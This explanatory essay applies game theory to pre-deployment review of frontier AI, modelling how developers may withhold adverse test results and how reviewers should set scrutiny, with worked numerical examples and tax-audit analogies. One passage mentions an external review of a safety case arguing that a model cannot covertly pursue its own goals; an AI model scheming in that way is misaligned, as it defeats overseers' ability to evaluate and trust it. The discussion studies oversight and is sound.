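# Voluntary Safety Evidence and Reviewer Scrutiny in Pre-Deployment Review

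## What do the developer and the reviewer each decide?

Pre-deployment review is the examination of a risky product by someone other than its maker before the product reaches the public. Its strictest form is approval regulation, which bars a firm from selling a product until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes extending approval regulation to AI, following the examples of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, now also submit some of their models to outside examination, under arrangements that vary in how binding they are.

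A developer seeking approval usually knows the most about its product, because it ran the tests. If it can also choose which results to submit, the reviewer can be misled even after reading the file carefully, because a file with no bad results may come from a safe product or from a developer who left the bad results out. The reviewer can tell the two apart by checking, but checking takes time and money. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, can help work out how much checking is worthwhile and how the prospect of checking changes what developers disclose. The simplest models of review have two players. The developer wants approval, holds private evidence about its product and chooses what to submit. The reviewer, who may be a regulator, a public institute or an auditor, checks the submission and approves or refuses it.

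### The order of moves

1. The developer tests its product and learns the results.
2. The developer chooses which results to submit.
3. The reviewer chooses how hard to check the submission.
4. The reviewer approves the product or refuses it.

The FDA's procedure for a new drug follows this order fairly closely. According to *Certified Safe*, the firm runs laboratory studies and then clinical trials on thousands of patients, files an application with the results, and waits six to ten months while a review team investigates and decides. But FDA experts oversee the trials while they run, and the FAA designs tests jointly with the manufacturer, so both agencies take part in the first move. In the basic game, the reviewer takes no part in that move, and the developer comes to the review with results that only it has seen.

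Many researchers favour having AI developers submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the format to industries such as energy and petrochemicals, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of certifying whatever followed the design rules. A safety case has a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their sketch for an AI model, the scope is a system that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is a chance of less than one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities such an event would require, and the evidence includes an evaluation report with the methods, the results and the script that ran the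 tests. The system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the reviewer of a safety case from the person who decides on it, but note that a regulator sometimes does both, as the reviewer in this game does.

Some of the material in a safety case is hard evidence, meaning evidence that its holder can withhold but cannot forge. For example, a time-stamped log of a test in which a model answered questions about growing a pathogen is hard evidence if the reviewer can trust the logging, but a developer's statement that it is satisfied with the results is not. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) uses a standard version of this idea that goes back to a 1985 article by R. A. Dye. With some probability, an agent has proof of its true quality and can either show it or claim to have none. Otherwise, it has no proof and can only say so. An agent that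 is hiding its proof can therefore submit exactly the same thing as an agent that has none.

This ambiguity occurs in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside team's review of a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The team looked for the hazard and risk analyses that engineers in other safety-critical industries would supply, but found none in the published paper and could not tell whether they existed.

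Withholding means leaving an adverse result out of a submission that otherwise looks favourable, and it requires no false statement. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. The site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The scores measured popularity, not safety, and the site's policy allowed the practice, but selective reporting can mislead a safety reviewer in the same way, even when every number in the submission is true.

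Scrutiny is the reviewer's effort to check a submission, and it varies in frequency and depth. An AI institute might rerun a developer's tests, read the raw transcripts, or demand the logs of every run and compare them with the runs in the report. In the DeepMind review, six people each spent about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total, on one safety case for one kind of risk. Much of that effort went into testing the argument itself, which is a broader task than searching for a missing result, the reviewer's task in the simplest models.

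An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no party gains by changing its own strategy. One can be hard to find. Suppose a laboratory always leaves out failed tests and a testing institute never asks for logs. The institute would do better to ask. But if it always asks, the laboratory does better to disclose, which makes asking a wasted effort, so the institute stops. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the same cycle in the inspection game, a simpler model in which an inspector decides whether to inspect and an individual decides whether to break the law. Whatever the outcome, one of them wants to switch.

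The cycle ends only with a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses at random with fixed odds. For example, an institute might demand the full logs for one clean submission in three, chosen by lottery. A player will randomise only between options that are worth the same to it, so each side's odds must make the other side's options equally good. A player's equilibrium odds therefore depend entirely on the opponent's payoffs, an odd result that *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains. In the inspection game both sides move at once, while a reviewer moves after reading a submission. This difference matters less than one might expect, because the submission looks the same in the two situations that the reviewer most wants to tell apart.

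### A promise to check and a wish to check

The reviewer can make the third move either after or before the submission arrives. With discretionary scrutiny, the reviewer reads the submission and then checks as much as seems worthwhile. With committed scrutiny, the reviewer fixes its policy before the submission arrives and follows it even if it would later prefer to skip the check. Everything else is the same in both cases, including the evidence, the cost of a check and what each party wants.

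A reviewer who commits to a checking policy before submissions arrive can still treat them differently. The policy could be to check every file that reports no problems and none that admits one, or to choose files at random with announced odds. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, analyse a decision-maker who relies on interested parties for information and can verify their claims at a cost, as the European Commission does when merging companies promise efficiency gains. In their main model, the best policy is to verify every decisive claim, meaning any claim that would change the decision.

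A reviewer with no fixed policy also wants to catch concealment, but committing to checks in advance still matters. Suppose the fear of checks has persuaded every developer to disclose its bad results. Every clean file is then honest, and checking one takes months of work and finds nothing. A reviewer who is free to choose will approve the file without checking it. Developers who foresee this have no reason to fear a check, so they stop disclosing bad results. To prevent this, the reviewer's promise to check has to hold even when checking no longer looks worthwhile. Erlanson and Kleiner note that, in their own result, the decision-maker binds itself to pay for verifications although, in equilibrium, it will never find anyone lying.

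A promise also needs something to make it binding. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) considers an inspector who announces the odds of an inspection and leaves each decision to a roulette wheel, or another randomising device whose odds outsiders can verify. More generally, *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) observes that the usual way to commit is to declare the rules publicly, so that the players can examine the incentives beforehand and verify the outcome afterwards. An internal memo recording that officials intend to check a third of clean files gives outsiders neither public rules nor a way to verify the odds.

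The value of commitment is the reviewer's best payoff with a binding policy minus its equilibrium payoff without one. It cannot fall below zero in models of this kind, because the reviewer can always commit to what it would have done anyway. Under Hancart's test, the value is zero if the reviewer, facing the developer's response to the best binding policy, would still choose that policy without being bound to it.

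### Duties, policies and pledges

Committed scrutiny is a binding policy that constrains the reviewer at the third move. Discussions of AI regulation often confuse it with two arrangements that apply to the developer at the second move. Under a legal duty to disclose, a developer that leaves out a bad result breaks a rule and may be penalized, but the duty does not determine whether anyone will check. With a voluntary pledge to share results, the developer tries to bind itself.

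Surveys of the field distinguish developers' legal obligations from their voluntary commitments. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) separates legal requirements, such as those of the European Union's AI Act, from voluntary sharing. It divides voluntary sharing into sharing under outside codes, such as the commitments that the White House secured in July 2023, and sharing under developers' own commitments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national arrangements, has separate indicators for statutory disclosure, safety commitments and statutory pre-deployment assessment. It also has an indicator for the supervision of disclosure duties, which is sensible because a country can enact a duty and never enforce it.

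A law may require an assessment but let the reviewer decide how thorough it should be when the file arrives. The simulated market in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) shows how a strict duty can coexist with discretionary scrutiny. Its regulator can request public safety pledges, require all providers to publish safety reports, or order a pre-deployment evaluation of a particular provider. When a language model plays the regulator, it chooses among these options month by month. Providers must comply with the reporting requirement, but they don't know in advance whether the regulator will order an evaluation.

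Economic theory makes a similar distinction. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies commitment by the sender of evidence to a disclosure policy, and contrasts this with a series of papers on whether the receiver gains from committing to a policy. The answer for one party need not hold for the other. If developers reliably kept a pledge to disclose, the reviewer would have much less to check. But *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes a fuller template for the documents in which developers describe their models, concedes that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. It suggests third-party audits as one of several supplements.

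### A constructed example

A small numerical example illustrates the conflict of interest. The numbers are invented and round to keep the arithmetic easy, and they are not estimates for any real laboratory or regulator.

A model is safe with probability p = 0.8. The developer learns whether its model is safe by running tests, which always produce an adverse result for an unsafe model and never for a safe one. The reviewer knows only p. It gains 1 from approving a safe model, loses H = 10 from approving an unsafe one, and gets 0 if it refuses. Each check reduces its payoff by c = 0.5.

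The developer gains 1 from approval. If it discloses an adverse result, the reviewer refuses the model and the developer gets r = 0.2, the value of releasing the model later, after repair. If the developer withholds an adverse result and a check finds it, the developer gets no approval and loses F = 1. The detection probability d, the chance that a check finds a withheld adverse result, is initially 1.

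| Model and submission | Reviewer's action | Developer gets | Reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, clean file | Approves without a check | 1 | 1 |
| Safe, clean file | Checks, then approves | 1 | 0.5 |
| Safe, clean file | Refuses without a check | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe, result disclosed | Refuses | 0.2 | 0 |
| Unsafe, result withheld | Approves without a check | 1 | −10 |
| Unsafe, result withheld | Checks, then refuses | −1 | −0.5 |
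| Unsafe, result withheld | Refuses without a check | 0 | 0 |

A developer with a bad result does best if it withholds the result and is not caught (1), less well if it discloses (0.2), and worst if it withholds and is caught (−1), so its choice depends on how likely it thinks a check is. The reviewer cannot simply trust files that show no bad result. If every developer with a bad result withheld it, approving every file unchecked would give the reviewer an average payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, which is worse than refusing them all.

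The example depends on several assumptions. A developer with a safe model has no document proving that there is no bad result. If it had one, the reviewer could demand it and would not need to check. The example also assumes that concealment has consequences, represented by the penalty F, whether through a law, a contract or lost reputation. Disclosure is therefore voluntary only in the sense that the developer can choose to hide a bad result. The reviewer does not collect F, so it does not check for the sake of the fines. Because the repaired model is worth 0 to the reviewer, the example probably understates what the public gains from disclosure.

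Perfect detection is the least realistic of the assumptions. Erlanson and Kleiner also study audits that sometimes fail. A failed audit agrees with whatever the party claimed, so a clean audit no longer proves honesty. Setting d below 1 has the same effect. They also consider costs that vary by case, since a claim with extensive documentation may take longer to audit, whereas c is the same for every file. Finally, the example assumes that a check never wrongly accuses an honest developer.

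In the example, the amount of testing is fixed, so the developer cannot avoid bad news by declining to look for it. The two parties meet only once, so neither can build a reputation, and no rival developer is racing to release first. The example also leaves out users and journalists. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) includes users who decide whether to adopt a system and commentators who investigate the developer's claims, so a concealed result could come to light even if the reviewer never checks. Finally, a model in the example is either safe or unsafe, and both parties know what those words mean. By contrast, the team that examined DeepMind's safety case had to adopt its own threshold for severe harm because the paper did not define it. The team set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

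## Why would a developer volunteer bad news?

A developer might disclose a bad result even if nobody will check its submission, because silence could make a worse impression than the result itself. Two economists published versions of this argument in 1981. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a monopolist with a new product can mislead first-time customers. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, introduced the persuasion game, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a customer or a regulator. Both found that, under certain conditions, the informed party reveals everything it knows.

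The reviewer reads silence as bad news, so the better of the silent developers disclose, and the reviewer then thinks even less of those who are still silent. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until nearly everyone has disclosed.

### The argument step by step

Suppose every model has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. The developer knows its model's score and can prove it for free. It may stay silent but cannot lie. The reviewer allows a wider release when it believes the score is higher, so every developer wants the reviewer's estimate to be as high as possible.

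1. If no developer disclosed, silence would tell the reviewer nothing, and it would put a silent developer's score at 50, the average.
2. Every developer with a score above 50 would then gain by disclosing.
3. That leaves only scores from 0 to 50 among the silent developers, so the reviewer lowers its estimate to 25.
4. Developers between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing, and the estimate falls to 12.5.
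5. The estimate keeps halving. In the end, only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to disclose.

Nobody has to act out these steps of reasoning. A reviewer that follows the argument to its end treats silence as the worst possible news from the start, and a developer that expects this discloses right away. Grossman stresses that the customers in his model can draw this inference without any past experience with the seller.

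The same logic applies to vague claims. In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples, a customer can conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Likewise, if a laboratory reports that its model refused "at least 90%" of dangerous requests, the reviewer should assume the figure is 90%.

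Milgrom's proof is shorter and works for any distribution of scores. A developer can always get an estimate equal to its true score by disclosing, so in equilibrium no developer accepts a lower one. But a reviewer that understands the developers' strategies is right on average, so its estimates cannot be higher than the true scores on average. Every estimate must therefore equal the true score.

The reviewer does not need a binding policy to assume the worst when a developer stays silent, because that is the most accurate belief available and holding it takes no effort. Checking does need one, because a reviewer that expects everyone to be honest would rather skip the check. Milgrom has to exclude one odd equilibrium, in which the buyer resolves to ignore all reports and the salesman therefore sends only uninformative ones. He excludes it by requiring the buyer to act in its own interest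 on whatever report arrives. Under that requirement, a reviewer with full discretion learns everything in this game.

If unraveling always worked, a legal duty to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying. In the constructed example, it would work if every developer could submit complete test logs for free and the reviewer could immediately see that they were complete. The reviewer would refuse any file without them. A developer with an unsafe model would then disclose its bad result, because disclosing is worth 0.2 to it and being refused without disclosing is worth nothing. The reviewer would approve the safe models, refuse the others and check none of them, for an average payoff of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

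### What the argument depends on

Unraveling requires four conditions:

- Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
- The reviewer knows that the developer has the evidence.
- The reviewer can verify the developer's claims at no cost.
- The reviewer treats silence with suspicion.

Each of these conditions can fail in practice. Theorists have studied the failures separately, and *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) lists three main groups of models, which cover claims that are only partly verifiable, uncertainty about what the informed party could disclose, and disclosure costs. A lack of suspicion differs from these because it is a failure in the reviewer's reasoning.

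### Suspicion of silence

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It finds that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If the decision-maker lacks these advantages, competition is not generally enough, although it may be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

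A reviewer of AI models can easily guess that the developer wants approval, but it is harder to know which variables are relevant. A reviewer that has never heard of a particular kind of test will not notice that its results are missing from the file, so the omission will not make it suspicious. This is probably a greater problem in a new field, where the list of important tests is still changing, than for a familiar product such as apples.

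Even people who know that something is missing may not draw the right conclusion. *Disclosure Paternalism* (Bertomeu, 2022) cites evidence from markets and laboratory experiments that people do not immediately assume the worst. For example, restaurants could have posted their hygiene grades at almost no cost, but many did so only when the law required it, and health outcomes then improved.

In Bertomeu's model, investors learn from experience instead of reasoning about motives. They value a silent firm at what silent firms were worth on average in the previous period. With the scores above, and with evidence always available, investors who began by valuing silent firms at 50 would find that they were worth 25 on average, then 12.5 in the next period. Each step of the unraveling argument would take one period, and investors would overpay at every step.

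Investors can learn this way only if they find out what the silent firms were worth, and Bertomeu assumes they do so at the end of each period. A reviewer of frontier AI might wait years to find out whether a model with an incomplete file was dangerous. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, the reviewer might see nothing wrong for a long time and become less suspicious.

Bertomeu also argues that a disclosure mandate can make investors too trusting. While the mandate works, they lose little money on silent firms and do not learn to distrust them. When firms later find a way around the rules, investors are badly prepared. The same could happen to an AI reviewer that relies on a legal duty to disclose and then encounters a kind of test the law does not cover.

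### Evidence that may not exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. In the model developed from this article, a developer hiding a bad result looks the same as one with no result.

How much a developer can hide depends on how often developers have no evidence. Let e be the probability that a developer has evidence, and let scores be uniform on 0 to 1 (the earlier scale divided by 100). Let x be the reviewer's estimate of a silent developer's score. A developer with evidence discloses only scores above x, so x is also the cutoff for disclosure.

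Two groups of developers are silent. The first group, a share 1 − e of all developers, has no evidence, and its average score is 1/2. The second group, a share e·x, has evidence but withholds it, and its average score is x/2. The reviewer's estimate has to equal the average across both groups:

x = [(1 − e)(1/2) + e·x(x/2)] / [(1 − e) + e·x]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

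e·x² + 2(1 − e)x − (1 − e) = 0

Its positive root is the cutoff:

x = (√(1 − e) − (1 − e)) / e

If e = 0.75, the cutoff is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1/3, and developers withhold every result below 1/3. Half of all developers disclose, a quarter have no evidence, and a quarter hide a bad result. The reviewer treats every silent developer as if it had scored 1/3. This is too generous to those hiding results, whose average score is 1/6, and too harsh on those without evidence, whose average is 1/2.

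The cutoff falls as evidence becomes more common:

| Probability of having evidence (e) | Results withheld | Share of developers who are silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Below 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | Below 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | Below 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | Below 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Unraveling returns slowly as e, the share of developers who have evidence, approaches 1. Even if only one developer in a hundred has no evidence, the others can still withhold the worst 9% of results, which matter most in a safety review.

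Greater suspicion does not solve this problem. Bertomeu points out that the equilibrium gives the lowest estimate that a reviewer can justify after silence. With e = 0.75, a reviewer that expected developers to withhold only results below 0.2 would estimate a silent developer's score at 0.35. If it expected them to withhold everything below 0.5, the estimate would still be 0.35, because the additional developers withholding results have higher scores. No consistent guess about what developers withhold brings the estimate below 1/3. If the reviewer treated silence as a score of 0, every developer with evidence would disclose it, leaving only developers without evidence silent. Their average score would be 1/2, so the reviewer would be underestimating them on average and would have a reason to raise its estimate.

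It helps if reviewers know more about whether the evidence exists. If a reviewer knows that a particular test has taken place, e is 1 for that test, and its absence from the file is damning. A rule requiring the test would have this effect if developers obeyed it, although developers who can choose whether to test at all may respond in other ways.

### The cost of disclosing

Disclosure can have drawbacks even for an honest developer. A detailed report on a model's knowledge of pathogens takes staff time, could reveal trade secrets and might help someone who wants to misuse the model. An influential 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia covers disclosure costs like these. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) extends that model and describes its setting as a manager of a risky asset who decides what to tell the market. In the extended version, the informed party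 may pay a third party to certify its evidence, and this payment works like any other disclosure cost.

Suppose every developer has evidence, scores are uniform on 0 to 1, and disclosing lowers a developer's payoff by k, measured on the same scale as the score. A developer with score s gets s − k if it discloses and the reviewer's estimate for silent developers if it doesn't. When everyone below a cutoff t is silent, that estimate is t/2. A developer at the cutoff does equally well either way, so t − k = t/2, which gives t = 2k.

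When disclosing a score reduces its value to the developer by k = 0.1, developers withhold scores below 0.2, and the reviewer estimates a silent developer's score at 0.1. A developer with a score of 0.15 would keep only 0.05 by disclosing, so it stays silent even though the reviewer then underestimates it. A developer with a score of 0.25 would keep 0.15, so it discloses. If k reaches 0.5, no developer discloses, because even a perfect score minus k is worth no more than the average estimate of 0.5 that a silent developer receives.

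A silent developer in this model always has a result, and the reviewer knows that it is below 0.2 but not how far below. In Dye's setting, by contrast, a silent developer may be safe and have no result to show. The two problems need different remedies. A reviewer could reduce disclosure costs by accepting sensitive results through a secure channel or by paying for certification, but neither step would reveal whether a silent developer has a result.

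Whitmeyer and Zhang find that a small certification fee for disclosing evidence can help the reviewer if the developer also has to pay to gather the evidence and does so in secret. The fee can help because it affects whether the developer gathers any evidence at all.

### Secret tests

A developer may also disclose some evidence and hide the rest. It can run extra tests without telling the reviewer and submit only the favourable ones, as companies did with their private model versions on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a test score depends only on luck, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. One run then averages 50, the best of four averages 80, and the best of nine averages 90. A best score of 80 is therefore ordinary for four runs, but a reviewer that doesn't know how many there were may mistake it for evidence of a good model.

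A reviewer that suspects hidden tests will discount even honest results. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) illustrates this with a professor who wants a pay rise from a dean. The professor's research is good with probability 1/5. The dean gives a small rise if she thinks the probability is at least 2/5 and a large one if she thinks it is at least 4/5.

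If the dean can see which tests take place, the professor does best with a lenient one, which good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. A pass raises the dean's estimate to exactly 2/5 and earns the small rise. But if the professor can test in secret, he gains by following a pass with a second, conclusive test and showing it only if it proves the research is good. The dean knows this, so if she sees only the first pass, she suspects that the second test went badly and discounts the first. To be believed, the professor has to begin with a stricter test, which bad research passes only one time in sixteen. A pass then raises the estimate to 4/5 and earns the large rise at once, so he has no reason to test again.

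*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses the problem more generally, using a model in which a sender runs one public experiment and can then run others in private. The motivating example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run further trials after approval and delay or conceal the findings.

They find that being unable to rule out secret experiments hurts the sender only if the receiver is unsure how many the sender could have run. If a reviewer knows that a developer had time for at most three more tests, the developer can prove it is hiding nothing by running three, even uninformative ones, and showing all the results. If the reviewer does not know the limit, the developer cannot prove that it has disclosed every test, however many it shows.

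This uncertainty most weakens the credibility of middling results. If a result already earns the most favourable decision, no hidden test could have improved on it, so the reviewer has less reason to doubt it. But when a result earns only a restricted release, the reviewer may suspect that the developer looked for something better and failed to find it. Developers with honest middling results would therefore benefit from a trustworthy record of every test they ran, even though it would also expose their failures.

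Secret evidence can also be the early part of a track record. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers a new hedge fund that trades privately before it accepts outside investors. The fund can choose the date from which it reports its returns. Investors don't know when trading began, so however long the published record is, it may leave out earlier losses. Unraveling fails here too, but the manager cannot profit simply by starting the record at the most flattering date, because investors allow for this. In equilibrium, some managers disclose early losses they could have left out, and investors treat them no worse for it.

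A developer can select its most favorable results even when the reviewer knows exactly how many exist. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations. If a developer has 50 results and the reviewer can read five, the developer submits the best five. The reviewer correctly assumes that the other 45 are no better than the worst of the five. But it cannot tell whether they are slightly worse or alarming, and whether the product is safe could depend on which they are.

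### Claims that are costly to verify

The remaining condition is that claims are easy to verify. Grossman's favourable cases are claims such as the weight of a diamond or the number of oranges in a box, which an outsider can confirm afterwards with almost no effort. He contrasts these with a doctor who wants to explain exactly what he has contributed to the study of ulcers, to a patient who might need four years of medical training to understand him. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody can easily verify that. If good sellers cannot credibly distinguish themselves from bad ones, buyers treat them alike, and bad sellers benefit at the expense of good ones.

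Grossman's solution is a warranty. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down. If the seller promises full compensation for a breakdown, the buyer no longer needs to know the car's quality. Buyers are suspicious of a seller that offers only partial cover, much as they are of a silent one, because they infer that it expects breakdowns.

For some AI products, a developer could offer a similar guarantee against errors that customers can observe. Such a guarantee is much less convincing for the dangers that concern a safety reviewer, because the victims of a catastrophe may not be customers, the damage may exceed everything the developer owns, and money cannot undo deaths. The reviewer would still need to examine the evidence before release.

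The basic models of Grossman, Milgrom, Dye and Verrecchia leave out the cost of examining evidence. In these models, submitted evidence needs no further examination, and the developer bears any cost of disclosure. Milgrom acknowledges that his own model makes a strong assumption about verification, since the buyer can verify even a seller's statement that it has reported everything it knows.

Suppose, in the constructed example, that developers cannot prove their logs are complete and the reviewer cannot check anything. If the reviewer approved every clean file, it would lose 1.2 on average. Refusing every clean file is not an equilibrium either, since developers with bad results would then disclose them to get 0.2, every remaining clean file would come from a safe model, and the reviewer would gain by approving those files. In equilibrium, the reviewer approves one clean file in five, chosen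 at random, and 40% of the developers with bad results withhold them. The reviewer then gains nothing on average from approving a clean file, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.

The reviewer's payoff is therefore 0, compared with 0.8 when complete logs are free and self-verifying. Checks could recover part of the difference, but each one lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.5. Checking every clean file would lower it by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average, even if every developer were honest.

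## What happens when the reviewer decides how hard to check after seeing the evidence?

With discretionary scrutiny, the reviewer in the constructed example reads each file and then decides whether a check is worth 0.5. It never checks a file that includes a bad result, because it refuses that model anyway. The remaining unknowns are how often the reviewer checks clean files and how often developers with bad results submit clean files.

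As in the inspection game, neither complete honesty nor complete concealment can last. If every developer with a bad result disclosed it, the reviewer would get 1 by approving a clean file at once but only 0.5 by checking first, so it would stop checking. If they all withheld bad results, the reviewer would get an average of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by checking a clean file, more than by approving it unchecked or refusing it. It would then check every file, and a developer who withheld a bad result would get −1.

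### Solving the example

In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise. A developer with a bad result withholds it with probability q, and the reviewer checks a clean file with probability s.

The reviewer randomises only if checking and approving unchecked are worth the same. A check costs c for certain and avoids a loss of H if the file hides a bad result. The two options are therefore equal when the chance that a clean file comes from an unsafe model is c/H = 0.5/10 = 0.05. That chance depends on q, because clean files come from all the safe models, a share p, and from the unsafe models whose developers withhold, a share (1 − p)q:

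(1 − p)q / [p + (1 − p)q] = c/H

Solving for q gives:

q = [p/(1 − p)] × [c/(H − c)] = 4 × 0.5/9.5 ≈ 0.21

A developer with a bad result randomises only if withholding is worth the same as disclosing. Withholding brings 1 if the reviewer does not check and −F if it does:

(1 − s) × 1 − s × F = r

s = (1 − r)/(1 + F) = 0.8/2 = 0.4

So about a fifth of the developers with bad results withhold them, and the reviewer checks two clean files in five. The outcomes for 1,000 models are as follows:

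| Model and submission | Reviewer's action | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, clean file | Approves without a check | 480 |
| Safe, clean file | Checks, then approves | 320 |
| Unsafe, result disclosed | Refuses | 158 |
| Unsafe, result withheld | Checks, then refuses | 17 |
| Unsafe, result withheld | Approves without a check | 25 |

About 2.5% of all models are unsafe and approved without a check. The reviewer's average payoff is 0.379, compared with 0 when it cannot check at all. The payoff would be 0.8 if the reviewer could tell which models were safe without checking and approved exactly those, but checks reduce it by 0.168 and approving unsafe models reduces it by 0.253.

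The reviewer finds nothing in nineteen out of every twenty checks. If checks uncovered hidden bad results much more often, that would mean more developers were hiding them and the reviewer should be checking more. The low rate is therefore not a sign of waste, though an auditor of the reviewer might see it as one.

The reviewer can be unpredictable without deliberately choosing at random. Suppose a check is slightly harder to carry out in some weeks than in others, depending on how busy the staff are, and the reviewer checks only in the easier weeks. A developer that cannot see the reviewer's workload then faces the same odds of being checked as it would if the reviewer chose at random.

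If more than 95% of models were safe, the reviewer would never check, even though it knew that every bad result was being withheld. Fewer than one in twenty models with clean files would be unsafe, so on average a check would not be worth making.

### Raising the penalty

The formula for q does not contain the penalty F. If a legislature raises F from 1 to 3, developers withhold as often as before, but the checking rate falls from 0.4 to 0.8/4 = 0.2.

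The larger penalty deters withholding at first. If the reviewer kept checking 40% of clean files, withholding would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and every developer would disclose. But the reviewer would then find nothing withheld in the clean files it checked, so it would check fewer of them. It could keep cutting back until withholding was again as good as disclosing, at a checking rate of 20%.

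Because the reviewer now misses more of the withheld results, the share of all models that are unsafe and approved rises from 2.5% to 3.4%. The reviewer's payoff stays at 0.379, since it saves as much on checks as it loses through bad approvals. But the public is worse off if an unsafe release does more harm than the 10 that the reviewer takes into account, for example because many of the victims live abroad. The savings on checks then do not cover the additional harm.

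Rewarding disclosure has a similar effect. If the value of a later release after repair rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the checking rate again falls to 0.2 and withholding does not change. The main difference is that developers with bad results are better off.

Making checks less burdensome does reduce withholding. Halving c to 0.25 lowers q from 0.21 to 0.10, because the reviewer is willing to check when only 2.5% of clean files are unsafe. The checking rate stays at 0.4, the share of models that are unsafe and approved falls to 1.2%, and the reviewer's payoff rises to 0.595. Doubling H, so that the reviewer cares twice as much about bad approvals, has the same effect on withholding.

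The penalty fails to reduce withholding because the reviewer responds to it. With a checking rate fixed in advance, a larger penalty would deter.

### Tax audits

The economic analysis of crime that Gary Becker began in 1968 generally treats the chance of detection as given, so a larger fine reduces offending. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, object that this leaves out the law enforcement agency. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reads a tax return before deciding whether to audit it, and adjusts its audits to what taxpayers do.

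In their model, a taxpayer has a high or a low income and reports one or the other. The IRS cannot commit to audits, and it audits only reports of low income, which correspond to clean files. The equilibrium is mixed, as in the constructed example. If taxpayers are indifferent to risk, the IRS audits a share T/(T + F) of the low-income reports, where T is the additional tax on a high income and F is the fine. More expensive audits lead to more evasion but don't change this share, much as c affects q but not s.

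Their result on fines is different, however. In their model, a larger fine reduces both auditing and evasion, although only an infinite fine would eliminate evasion. Evasion falls because their IRS maximises revenue and keeps the fines. A larger fine makes it more profitable to catch an evader, so the IRS is willing to audit at a lower rate of evasion.

If the reviewer in the constructed example also kept the penalty, a successful check would be worth H + F instead of H. Developers with bad results would withhold them 19% of the time with F = 1 and 16% of the time with F = 3. But the checking rate would still halve, and the share of all models that are unsafe and approved would rise from 2.3% to 2.6%. That share would return to 2.3% only when F reached 6.

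Graetz and colleagues also consider an IRS that cares only about how much undeclared income it uncovers, net of audit costs. The size of the fine then has no effect on evasion, as in the constructed example. A safety institute that passes any fines on to the treasury is closer to this kind of agency. But if its staff win promotion or public credit for exposing concealment, and more so when the penalty is large, they have some of the incentives of an agency that keeps the fines.

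Some taxpayers in the model are habitual compliers, who report honestly whatever the incentives. When their share falls, the other taxpayers each evade less often, and total evasion stays the same. Likewise, if half of the developers in the constructed example always disclosed, the other half would withhold 42% of their bad results instead of 21%, and the reviewer would face the same number of misleading files. Honest developers reduce that number only if fewer than 21% of developers are willing to withhold. The reviewer then stops checking, and all the developers who are willing to withhold do so.

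Graetz and colleagues find that if the IRS's budget is too small for the audit rate that deters evasion, every strategic taxpayer with a high income generally evades. They suspect that this is largely an artefact of the model's having only two income levels. With a range of incomes, a tighter budget increases underreporting more gradually.

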